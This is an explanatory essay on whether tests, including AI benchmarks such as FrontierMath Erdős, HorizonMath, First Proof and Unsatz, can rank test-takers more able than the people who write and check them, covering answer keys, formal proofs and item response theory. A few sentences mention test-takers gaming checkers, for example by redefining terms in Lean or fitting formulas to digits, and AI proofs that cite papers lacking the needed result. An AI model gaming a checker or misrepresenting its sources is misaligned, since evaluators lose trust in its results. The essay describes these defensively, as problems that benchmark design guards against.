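# Whether a test can rank test-takers who are more able than its designers

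## How a test turns answers into a ranking

Educational and psychological tests rank people by their answers to a set of questions. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025) trace examinations for government posts in China back more than 3,000 years in *The History of Educational Measurement*. AI developers now rank their systems in much the same way. The people who write a test usually know more about its subject than the people who take it. When they do not, it is unclear whether the ranking can be trusted at all.

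Suppose a teacher sets a mathematics exam of 40 questions, and one pupil in the class is better at mathematics than she is. She works out the answers, marks the papers, adds up the marks and ranks the class. Her answer to question 31 contains a mistake that she cannot see. The pupil answers it correctly and loses the mark, while a classmate who makes the same mistake as the teacher gains it. If the two score the same on the other questions, the classmate ranks higher. The teacher's other 39 answers are correct, so the pupil's ability earns marks on those questions as usual.

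### Items, scores and what they measure

Testers call each question or task an item, and its recorded right answer the key. An item bank is a stock of items with known statistical properties, from which a testing organisation can assemble one exam after another. The total score is the number of items that a test-taker (a person or an AI system) gets right, or the sum of the marks. Each total comes from a row in a table. According to *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, any evaluation of AI produces a table with one row per test-taker, one column per item, and an entry for how that test-taker did on that item. The table for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, has 134 rows and 500 columns. Each of its rows stands for a model together with the program that runs it and gives it tools, so the total score is for the pair.

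The teacher wants the totals to show who is good at mathematics. Mathematical ability is the construct, the attribute that a test is meant to measure. Anything else that raises or lowers scores is a test artefact, such as awkward wording, lucky guesses or having seen the questions before. Artefacts also affect AI systems' scores. According to the Stanford chapter, the same model gets different scores on the same items of the programming test BigCodeBench when the testers change the format of the prompt.

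Reliability is the consistency of scores across different versions of a test, different occasions and different markers. It doesn't show whether the answer key is right. If the teacher marks the papers again next week with the same wrong key, the pupil gets the same total, and the exam looks perfectly reliable. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated reading of the scores, in this case that a higher rank means more of the construct. The same exam can be valid for one reading but not for another. The teacher's exam may be good evidence of who has learned this term's syllabus but poor evidence of who is the best mathematician in the school.

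Professional test makers spread the teacher's work over many people. ETS (2014), a US testing organisation, sets out a usual order of steps in its standards but does not require the same steps for every test. The makers define the construct and the population, then write items to a detailed specification. Reviewers who know the subject check the items for accuracy, wording and suitable difficulty. The makers then try the items out on people who resemble the intended test-takers and analyse the responses. Using these responses to estimate the items' properties, above all their difficulty, is called calibration, and the people who respond are the calibration sample. The makers assemble the test from the items they keep, give it and score it. They also collect evidence on its validity, which should begin with the first design decisions.

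Huff, Nichols and Schneider (2025), in *Designing and Developing Educational Assessments*, criticise the same routine, in which item writers and statisticians have traditionally worked in separate teams, with the writers handing over to the statisticians. Most older educational tests were mainly meant to rank people, for instance for college admission or to find the top 2% for a gifted programme, whereas the school tests they discuss sort pupils into performance levels. The handover matters here because the statistician receives a file of scored responses and doesn't need to be able to answer any of the items.

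### Order and distance

A claim about the order of test-takers is weaker than a claim about the distances between them, and easier to defend. Suppose pupils A, B and C score 9, 6 and 5 on a test of ten items. The teacher adds ten more items, all of which A and B solve and C does not. The totals are now 19, 16 and 5. The order has not changed, but the gap between B and C has grown from 1 mark to 11, although no pupil's ability has changed. The size of the gaps depended on which items the teacher happened to include.

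A percentage score means little by itself because it depends on how hard the test is. ETS notes that 60% on a difficult test may indicate more knowledge than 80% on an easier one. Testers often report a percentile rank instead, such as the 84th percentile of a national sample, which shows only where the test-taker ranks in that sample.

The choice of items can also affect the order. If A is stronger in algebra and B in geometry, a test with mostly geometry items can put B first. Still, a ranking of test-takers more able than the designer only has to get their order right, while a claim that one AI system is twice as able as another requires much more.

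### Above the author, the sample or the hardest item

People who say that a test-taker has outgrown a test may mean that the test-taker is more able than its author, more able than everyone in the calibration sample, or above the level of the hardest item. Any of these can be true without the other two.

If the teacher and her pupil both sit another school's exam, and she gets 31 out of 40 while he gets 37, he is the more able of the two. But she calibrated her own items on 300 former pupils, several of whom would have scored 38 or 39 on that exam. The pupil is therefore within the range of her sample, and her test still has questions hard enough to measure him. His ability does, however, raise doubt about whether her answer key is correct.

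Suppose a university lecturer writes a test for first-year students, calibrates it on them and gives it to a doctoral student. The lecturer knows more than the doctoral student and the answer key is correct, but nobody in the calibration sample was as able as the doctoral student, so any estimate of how the items function at that level is an extrapolation. The same problem arises when people compare AI systems with humans. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that claims of "human-level" performance depend on the test and on the particular people in the human sample. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, it reports that experts in the field average about 70% and leading models score 85–88%. A model that beats the experts' average may still score below some of them, and the sample may not include the best people in the field.

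The difficulty of the hardest item also limits which test-takers a test can rank. Two professional mathematicians who take a primary-school arithmetic test will both get full marks, so their scores cannot show which is better, even if the test's author is a better mathematician than both. The score region where this happens is called the ceiling. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) builds an economic model of AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) around it. In the model, an item separates test-takers best when its difficulty is close to their ability, and not at all when everyone solves it or everyone fails it. As systems improve, more of the useful information therefore comes from the hardest items.

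Esposito and Zhang assume in their model that an item's difficulty rises with the quality of the expert judgement behind it, and they therefore hold that tests for the best systems need authors near the limit of human ability. Their data, which cover over a thousand credentialed professionals on the platform micro1, concern the premium for scarce expertise. The data do not show whether a less able author can write a hard item, and it is often easy to ask a question that one cannot answer.

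### Where the designer's competence enters

The designer's ability can affect the result at four points. First, she can only write questions about what occurs to her, so a method she has never met will probably not be on the test. Second, she may record a wrong answer in the answer key. Third, grading is a separate risk only for open-ended questions. A machine can check multiple-choice answers against the key, but a proof or an essay needs a reader, and a reader who cannot follow an unusual proof may mark it down. Fourth, someone has to decide what the scores mean, such as whether a high total shows mathematical talent, or whether a question that most of the class failed was hard or just badly worded.

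*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list of failures for AI testing. People may become unable to reliably write questions at the frontier, verify a proposed answer, judge a long solution as a whole, or tell a difficult question from an ambiguous one. The paper uses the term "post-comprehension regime" for the situation where existing methods can no longer measure significant improvement in the best models and at least one of these failures has set in. The failures can occur separately, since someone who could not have found a proof may still be able to follow it.

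### Whether the author's level matters

One view is that the test author's ability hardly matters, because the responses determine both how hard the questions are and how the test-takers rank. If 90% of a class solve question 7 and only 20% solve question 12, then question 12 is harder for that class, even if the teacher who wrote them thought question 7 was the hardest. The idea goes back to the beginnings of mental testing. Alfred Binet developed an intelligence test in France to identify children who needed special schooling, and Clauser and colleagues recount that he and Théodore Simon introduced the use of plots of performance against age in developing a test. Item response theory uses statistical models to estimate the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers from one table of responses. ETS likewise wants trial data on new items whenever feasible. Otherwise, its standards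 fall back on clues such as the number of operations an item requires or how close the wrong options are to the correct answer.

Marro and colleagues had eight language models write 352 mathematics questions, one per model in each of 44 fields, and answer one another's. A statistical model inferred the questions' difficulty only from which models succeeded and which failed. The resulting order of the models agreed well with their order on three competitions written by humans, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement). When automated judges were not unanimous about a disputed claim of error, human judges decided. Using a single model as the judge instead, even one as weak as GPT-3.5, barely changed the ranking, with rank correlations of at least 0.98.

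That is real evidence that a judge can help to rank test-takers far more able than the judge, but it has limits. The eight models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, which made much of the ordering easy, and the four strongest clustered at the top. The method also needs a field in which a wrong answer can be refuted by something a judge can check in isolation, such as a false step or a counterexample. Marro and colleagues say that some fields lack this property.

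Responses alone don't determine a ranking, because someone must first score each one as a one or a zero by comparing it with the key. On the teacher's exam, the pupil's correct answer to question 31 is scored zero because the key is wrong. Binet and Simon hardly had to worry about this, since they were abler than every child they tested and could check their results against the children's ages.

Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, starts from the scoring and reaches the opposite answer. He imagines evaluating chess programs, starting in 1970, by having grandmasters grade their moves. For decades the grades would have put the programs in roughly the right order. By the late 1990s this would have begun to fail, because the moves that grandmasters prefer are not always the moves that win. A decade later every engine was better than the best humans, and the grades would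 have been meaningless. Chess programs can still be ranked because they can play one another. Manheim also allows for objective checks, such as checking a rigorous proof or counting the accidents of self-driving cars. Without a contest or an objective check, he argues, scores based on human judgement stop reflecting improvement somewhere around the level of the best humans.

His medical example shows that the result can be worse than a plateau. An AI system finds a cancer that no human can see on the scan, and the human-made key counts the finding as an error. Suppose that 25 of 100 patients have cancer, but the experts who made the key could see only 20 of the cases.

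| System | Scans it marks as cancer | Score against the experts' key | Score against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | the 20 that the experts saw | 100 | 95 |
| Y | all 25 | 95 | 100 |
| Z | 15 of the 20 that the experts saw | 95 | 90 |

The best system, Y, scores below X and the same as Z, the worst. Manheim grants that later diagnoses would show that Y was right, but he thinks it unlikely that anyone would go back and check. Treatments are even harder to score. If doctors reject a better prescription because it looks wrong to them, no patient takes it, so there is no outcome to correct the score.

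Manheim offers thought experiments and no measurements, and nobody ran the chess trial he describes. He also conflates two situations that the earlier examples kept separate. In the grandmaster and cancer-scan examples, the test-takers are more able than the people who decide the correct answers. He adds that humans and AI systems both get perfect scores on the hardest contests, so nobody can tell how far apart they are. This is a ceiling effect, which is fixed by adding harder questions, not by correcting the answer key.

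Even so, his argument bears on the step that the other view takes for granted, that the answers are scored correctly. Once they are, response data can show which items are hard and who did best on them. But when the test-taker knows more than the person who set the answer key, whether the scoring can be correct depends on how that person got the answers.

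## Where the right answers come from when the author could not solve the question

The teacher made her answer key by working through the exam herself, so the key could only be as good as her mathematics. Other methods require less skill from the author, and some never require the author to know the answer. Several groups have used this last kind to test AI systems on problems that nobody has solved.

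### More time, books and colleagues

An author can match a more able test-taker by working under better conditions. If the teacher spends a weekend on question 31 with her textbooks and asks two colleagues to solve it separately, she will probably find her mistake, even though the pupil would still beat her in a three-hour exam.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used this advantage to test AI systems on research-level mathematics. They asked mathematicians for problems they had solved in their own research but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. Another expert checked every proof. The AI systems had 24 hours for all ten problems, while the mathematicians had taken as long as they needed. The advantage also depended on secrecy, so the mathematicians agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system unless its provider kept no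 data.

This works in any subject that has experts, and for long answers as well as short ones. It takes a lot of their time, and it only works for questions they can eventually solve. It can also produce wrong answers, because colleagues who learned from the same books may share the author's mistake. Even careful experts make many mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) mentions an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted.

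### Building the question from its answer

An author can also start from the answer. For example, they can multiply the primes 83 and 97 to get 8,051, then ask for the two prime factors of 8,051. With much longer primes, a computer can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, so the author has a key that is certain to be right even though finding the factors from the product may be far beyond them.

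What the question measures is less certain. One test-taker divides 8,051 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and succeeds at the 23rd prime, 83. Another notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Both get the mark, though only the second needed an idea. On longer numbers, a test-taker with more computers can beat one with better ideas, and anyone who has seen the author's two primes can answer without being able to factor the number.

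Testers call the general method automatic item generation. A program fills in a template or draws a random case, and computes the answer at the same time. Writing the program takes skill, but each further item takes almost no effort. The method suits tasks that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. An author can differentiate a function and ask for the integral of the result, or put a fault into a working program and ask where it is.

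Reversed questions can have right answers that the author did not think of. Suppose the author doubles a number repeatedly, writes down 2, 4, 8 and asks what comes next. The intended answer is 16. But a test-taker could notice that the differences are 2 and 4, expect the next difference to be 6, and answer 14 with equally good reason.

*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) avoids this problem in a test of scientific discovery. Its program uses a private random seed to generate a hidden system, such as two animal populations that compete through two unobserved resources. An AI runs experiments on the system within a limited budget and proposes equations. The score depends only on how well those equations predict experiments the AI has not seen, including unfamiliar conditions, interventions and much longer runs. Of the 230 final answers that passed, 224 differed in their terms from the equations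 that had generated the data, so a marker comparing formulas might have rejected most of them.

The test works without anyone having to be able to discover the hidden system. Ji and colleagues instead checked that each system was discoverable, keeping it only if its true equations, fitted to experiments that the budget allowed, passed the same tests. Nine language models were tested on 80 systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, each significantly more than the next model. The other seven solved 17 to 24, too close for the test to separate them. This gives a usable ranking at the top, but only on simulated systems, and the test-takers had the small modelling language in which the program writes every system, which they would not have for real ecosystems.

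### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Sometimes the author does not know an answer but can check whether a proposed one is right. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places, as the rows (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, added the 668-row case to a test in February 2026, when nobody had found a grid of that size. Checking a proposed grid means comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, which a computer does quickly. That August, Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and the company's model Claude.

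Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announced the test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, with 14 unsolved problems, each with its own checking program. By the end of July 2026, it had 50 problems. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) built a similar test, HorizonMath, from 113 mostly unsolved problems. They call the difference between the effort of finding a solution and the effort of checking it the generator–verifier gap. Some of their problems require finding an object that nobody has found, some require improving on a published record, and the largest group requires finding an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only compute approximately.

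Formulas are the weakest case. HorizonMath accepts a formula if its value matches the reference value to as many as 20 digits, which is strong evidence but not proof. For example, e^(π√163) is less than one trillionth below the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744. A test-taker could also pass by fitting an expression to the digits without understanding where they come from. To discourage this, Wang and colleagues show at most five significant figures of the reference value, and a language model screens the answers for forbidden shortcuts.

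Mathematicians have to put a lot of work into the checking programs, which can still be wrong. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their checkers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. That kind of fault only lowers the scores of test-takers who solve the problem. A checker can also accept a solution that took less insight than the problem's author intended, such as one a company found by running a search on a supercomputer for a month.

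Only some questions have answers that a program can check. A program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it usually cannot confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* therefore estimates that 10% to 40% of its open problems have no solution that the checkers could accept. One problem amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, and mathematicians had no consensus on whether the conjecture is true. While such a question is open, nobody can tell whether a test-taker failed for lack of ability or because the problem has no acceptable solution.

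The same page describes a use of factoring in which the author doesn't know the factors' significance in advance but relies on a belief about mathematics. Experts think no program could factor certain large integers within a set time without a general breakthrough, so the checker takes success as evidence of one, an inference that depends on the experts being right.

Optimisation problems are easier for the designer, who needs no final answer to score them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the example of AlgoTune, which measures how much an AI system can speed up numerical programs. A faster program gets a higher score, even if nobody knows the fastest possible one. Such a test can keep ranking systems long after they have passed the best human.

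### Formal proof

Most mathematical questions call for a proof of a general statement, which an expert must normally read and check. A proof written in the programming language Lean doesn't need an expert reader, because a small program at Lean's core checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A question's author can therefore rely on the result without being able to find or follow the proof. Test-takers can also prove that a conjecture is false, so a question about an object that doesn't exist can still be answered. A few conjectures might be neither provable nor disprovable from Lean's axioms, and no test-taker could solve those.

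An author who cannot solve a question still has to state it correctly. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom discuss problem 741 from a collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). Part of the problem concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that the set contains. Density has several definitions, and an AI system disproved the statement under one and proved it under another, while it is still open under a third. Anyone writing an answer key for the English wording would first have had to choose a definition.

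Deciding what an unclearly stated problem means takes expertise. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, and according to Quanta Magazine (2026) he had to work out the most sensible version of those that Erdős had stated unclearly. The work grows with the number of solutions. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

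A test-taker might also try to cheat the checker, for example by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom use a program called Comparator, which requires the statement and all its definitions to match the trusted copy exactly and then rechecks the whole proof from scratch.

Lean proofs can be far longer than ordinary ones. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture in an 18-page proof, and that a later effort to put it into Lean took 1.2 million lines of code. The main reason was one deep result that was missing from Lean's library. The paper could cite it, but the Lean version had to derive it from first principles.

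### Waiting for the answer

Question authors need to know the least when the answer depends on future events. For example, *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, was about the number that Epoch AI's index would show on 1 May 2026. Neither the author nor the 118 forecasters who took part could look up the answer, which turned out to be one or fewer.

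Later events can show which answers were right in politics, economics and medicine, where no program can check an argument. In Manheim's example of the cancer scans, later diagnoses would have corrected the experts' answer key. The main drawback is the wait, since an AI system may go out of use before the right answers are known.

Luck is a bigger problem here than with primes or proofs. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. Forecaster B says 60%, which is exactly right, and forecaster A says 80%. A common penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't:

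| | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (80%) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| B (60%) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

B is the better forecaster, but on a single question A wins 60% of the time. Over 100 such independent questions, B comes out ahead about 97% of the time. Questions about the same election or the same company are not independent, so a real test needs more questions. Inside information also spoils the ranking, as seeing the two primes does, because an employee who has seen an unreleased result can beat a forecaster with better judgement.

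Even when later events settle a forecasting question, someone must still decide what happened. In August 2026 Epoch AI credited humans with solving one open problem because it was not clear that AI had contributed the core ideas. A month later it introduced a "human + AI" label and suggested counting such cases as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. A question about the number of AI solutions could have a different correct answer under the new rule.

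### Tests made of unsolved problems

Open problems seem ideal for testing a system that may be more able than its examiners. The system cannot have memorised an answer, because none exists, and success shows that it can do something people have not done. AI companies already announce such successes, but announcements make a poor test. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce their successes but not their failures. The cost and the amount of human help are often unknown too, and different models rarely attempt the same problems.

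FrontierMath Erdős fixes these conditions in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems open in August 2026, looking for the most difficult and interesting. Each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It can use some software and a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but not the internet. The table compares the first results with those of the other tests.

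| Test | Problems | Who knew the answers beforehand | How answers are checked | First results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | nobody | Lean | one model 3%, four models 0% |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 14, later 50 | nobody | a program for each problem | no percentage scores |
| HorizonMath | 113 | nobody, for most of them | programs | most leading models under 10% |
| First Proof, second batch | 10 | the authors, privately | two or three referees per solution | at least one system passed on 7 problems |

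The 3% score came from a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. Astra also disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. That attempt cost $405 at the model's actual prices, slightly over the budget, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. Counting it would have raised the score to 4%.

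In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 at least once. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, but problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each. A single attempt can therefore miss a problem that the model can solve. The benchmark run and these further attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) recorded 17 of the 68 problems as already solved by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release that month. That count includes solutions from anyone, so it is not a new score for any one model. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's system had attempted about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, a rate of about 9%, and that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used. The release is strong evidence of what the system can do, but it provides little evidence about whether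 a competitor given the same problems and computing time would have done better.

HorizonMath has produced six new results, three from GPT-5.4 Pro and three from GPT-5.6 Sol. Open Problems differs from the other tests because Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it. Its value lies in the individual solutions, and Epoch AI says it gives no score for comparing models. The order in which problems are solved isn't a fair comparison either, since Epoch AI sells access to the checkers and OpenAI was the only buyer as of September 2026.

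First Proof uses solved problems instead of unsolved ones, so every item certainly has a solution. Its organisers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that academic teams had built around public models. Thirty referees graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports six or seven passes out of ten for the best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and four or five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The counts are ranges because some solutions were on the border between minor and major revisions. The order of these two systems is the same either way, but ten problems are too few to say much about how they would do on others.

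The referees could accept proofs that differed from the authors' own. One system solved problem 5 with a new approach that impressed them, and it might have lost the mark if they had graded it only against the human proof. But the AI proofs were hard to grade. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems often wrote out the routine parts of an argument in great detail and passed quickly over the most difficult step, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the result they needed. A less expert referee could easily pass such a proof and rank the system too high.

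### What these tests give up

Four of the five models on FrontierMath Erdős scored zero, so the test cannot rank those four. They are hardly all equal. Claude Fable 5.1 was clearly ahead of seven other models on the hidden systems of Ji and colleagues, but it tied with GPT-5.5 at zero on the Erdős problems. A zero is also weak evidence about any one model. A model with a 3% chance of solving each problem, equal to Astra's score, would still solve none of the 68 in about one run out of eight.

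The evidence for Astra's lead over the others is stronger than the score of two to nil suggests. If Astra and another model were equally likely to solve each of the two problems that separate them, Astra would be the one to solve both a quarter of the time, so the score alone is weak evidence. But Astra solved those two problems ten times out of ten, always for less than $300, and a model equally good at them would almost certainly have solved at least one in its own run.

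Removing solved problems makes scores of zero more likely. Once a solution is public, later models may learn it in training, so Epoch AI plans to leave out any problem solved before a model's training cutoff. If it left out all 17 solved problems, the test would have 51 left, probably the harder ones. Two models that could each have solved a few of the 17 might then both score zero.

Requiring proofs in Lean also changes what the test measures. Suppose model A finds proofs of 12 conjectures but writes only 3 of them in Lean, while model B finds 8 and writes 6. B ranks higher, although A is better at finding proofs. Epoch AI gave this as one reason for not using Lean in Open Problems. Using checkers instead biases the test towards combinatorics, number theory and questions that ask for a concrete object, and Epoch AI concedes that AI may be especially well suited to such questions.

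All of these tests rank test-takers by how well they solve problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematical research, and none of the four tests measures it. Testing is harder still outside mathematics and programming, because no proof checker exists for a legal argument, a historical explanation or a medical treatment plan. For such work, Epoch AI suggests judging AI systems the way people already judge one another, for example by whether they can publish a law review article. This would let tests cover more abilities, but they would rely on expert judgement again, where Manheim expects it to fail.

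### The people who write and check the items

Esposito and Zhang conclude from problems of this kind that expertise will become the scarce input. As AI systems improve, they expect the cost of each hard enough item to rise faster and faster, because so few people can write one. In their view, ten thousand moderately skilled authors cannot replace a hundred excellent ones, because the larger group would produce many easy and medium items, which the best systems all solve.

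The rising cost is an assumption of their model, and their evidence for it is indirect. On the platform micro1, the premium that professionals earned over their ordinary pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. This suggests that people who can do hard evaluation work are scarce. But the tasks were in law, medicine, engineering and finance, and it is possible that few or none of them were test items for the strongest AI systems. The platform also makes money by supplying such experts.

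The tests described here suggest a narrower version of the argument, in which the scarce person need not be able to solve the item. A generator like the one Ji and colleagues built can supply unlimited new items, and Marro and colleagues had the tested models write the questions. For HorizonMath, AI agents searched the literature and compiled a long list of candidate problems, which human experts then cut down. Wang and colleagues say that this made collecting the problems much cheaper.

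People still have to choose problems worth solving, state them correctly and read the answers that no program can check, and few can do this well. Bloom selected the 68 Erdős problems, reviewed the formal statements that AI had written for 18 of the conjectures, and sits on the three-person editorial board of Open Problems. Relying so heavily on one expert also affects the content. Seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of his. First Proof needed 30 specialists to grade 39 solutions, and it would need them again for every new system. Lauren Williams, one of its organisers, called grading AI-generated proofs "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American.

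The supply of ready-made problems is also shrinking. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, solved dozens of open problems in mathematics within a few months. Other people solved two of the open problems chosen for *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) while the set was still being prepared. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Tao warns that results may arrive faster than people can review them.

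Even the best experts cannot reliably say how hard an unsolved item is. The mathematicians who contributed the first Open Problems guessed how long the person best suited to each problem would need for an even chance of solving it. The shortest guess was one to four weeks and the longest was three to ten years. According to Epoch AI, the mathematicians generally warned that their guesses might be no better than noise.

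## Measuring how hard each question is

Experts are poor at predicting difficulty even when they know the subject well and the questions have settled answers. Bourque, Skinner and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of the Ebel standard-setting method*, had 49 physicians rate 203 multiple-choice questions from a Canadian certification exam as easy, medium or hard. They compared the ratings with the share of borderline candidates who answered each question correctly. The correlation was 0.12, where 1 is perfect prediction and random ratings would give about 0. The physicians also rated each question's relevance, and a score combining the two ratings had a correlation of 0.22 when they had the answer key and 0.05 when they did not.

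The physicians had only 35 minutes of preparation, and most of the questions were easy for the candidates, which left little variation to predict. Bourque and colleagues put the average correlation in earlier studies at around 0.40. More training may not help much, since the medical teachers in *The impact of repeated item development training* reached only 0.14 after several rounds. Experts can still judge difficulty to some extent. In *Relationships between Bloom's taxonomy, judges' estimation of item difficulty and psychometric properties*, a panel sorted exam questions for medical students into three difficulty classes and classified 54% of them correctly. The questions it called difficult were harder on average than those it called easy.

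These raters were physicians and teachers judging questions for trainees and students, so they knew more than the test-takers. They still could not reliably predict which questions would be hard. Test makers therefore have good reason to estimate difficulty from test-takers' responses, whoever wrote the questions.

### The Rasch model

The simplest estimate is the share of test-takers who get an item right. Its weakness is that it depends on who took the test: 90% of a selective school might solve an item that half of another school fails. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model that separates the item from the people. Every test-taker has an ability θ (theta) and every item a difficulty b on the same scale, and the chance P of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

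P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above, and falls to 27% when it is one unit below. Testers call the unit a logit because θ − b is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

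Suppose A has an ability of 2 and B has an ability of 1, and both try an easy item and a hard one.

| Item | A's chance | B's chance | A's odds | B's odds | A's odds divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy (b = 0) | 88% | 73% | 7.39 | 2.72 | 2.7 |
| hard (b = 3) | 27% | 12% | 0.368 | 0.135 | 2.7 |

The last column is the same for both items because the difficulty cancels out of the ratio, leaving exp(θ_A − θ_B). Rasch concluded that a comparison of two people need not depend on which items they take, a property he called specific objectivity. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, this property lets testers compare AI models that took different items, provided the Rasch model fits the data.

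Ability cancels in the same way when testers compare two questions. Suppose 100 pupils in a school solved exactly one of questions 7 and 12, with 80 solving question 7 and 20 solving question 12. The odds are 4 to 1, so question 12 is harder by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4 logits. A more able school would have fewer pupils who miss either question, but the expected split among those who solve exactly one would still be 4 to 1. Testers need the answer key for this calculation, but they don't need anyone to judge how hard the questions are.

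### Slope, guessing and slips

In the Rasch model every item separates able from less able test-takers equally sharply. Real items differ, so the two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 1.5 and b = 2, a test-taker at θ = 1 succeeds 18% of the time and one at θ = 3 succeeds 82%. With a = 0.5, they would succeed 38% and 62% of the time, so the item would be much weaker evidence of which one is better.

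On a multiple-choice test even a test-taker who knows nothing gets some answers right. The three-parameter model, which Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend for AI evaluation among other tools from human testing, adds a lower limit c for the chance of success. Blind guessing among four options would give c = 0.25. The four-parameter model adds an upper limit d, the upper asymptote, for items on which even the ablest test-takers sometimes lose the mark:

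P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Setting d = 1 gives the three-parameter model. Setting c = 0 as well gives the two-parameter model, and then setting a = 1 gives the Rasch model. The table shows how the limits change the chance of a correct answer on the item with a = 1.5 and b = 2.

| c and d | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 | θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0, d = 1 | 18% | 50% | 82% | 99% |
| c = 0.25, d = 1 | 39% | 63% | 86% | 99% |
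| c = 0.25, d = 0.95 | 38% | 60% | 82% | 94% |

At θ = b, the chance of a correct answer is always halfway between c and d. A d slightly below 1 may reflect careless slips, and a very low d can be a sign that the answer key is wrong.

The extra parameters weaken Rasch's claim. When items differ in discrimination, the ratio of two people's odds becomes exp(a(θ_A − θ_B)), so the size of A's advantage depends on the item. But as long as a is positive and d is above c, the abler person still has the better chance on every item, so the looser models preserve the order of test-takers.

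In the Rasch model, the total score contains all the information about ability that the responses provide. This is not true in the two-parameter model, where the ability estimate depends on which items a test-taker solves. Someone who solves an item with a = 2 and misses one with a = 0.5 gets a higher estimate than someone who does the reverse, though both have one mark.

If one test-taker is better at algebra and the other at geometry, no choice of a, c and d helps, because neither is ahead on every item. Testers can rarely check who is ahead on a single item when the test-takers are people, because each person answers it once. An AI model can answer the same item a hundred times, and Stanford AIMS Lab points out that testers can then estimate its chance of success directly and check whether one model leads on every item.

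The models also assume local independence, which means that among test-takers of equal ability, success on one item does not predict success on another. Ten questions on one reading passage break this assumption. A pupil who misreads the passage may lose all ten marks, and the model will count one mistake as ten separate pieces of evidence.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Neither the abilities nor the difficulties are known, so a computer program estimates both from the table of responses. It begins with rough values, calculates the chance of a right answer in every cell, and adjusts the values until the observed table is as probable as possible. For the Rasch model, the result can be checked by adding up these chances. Each test-taker's chances across all the items must add up to the number of items they solved, and each item's chances across all the test-takers must add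 up to the number of people who solved it.

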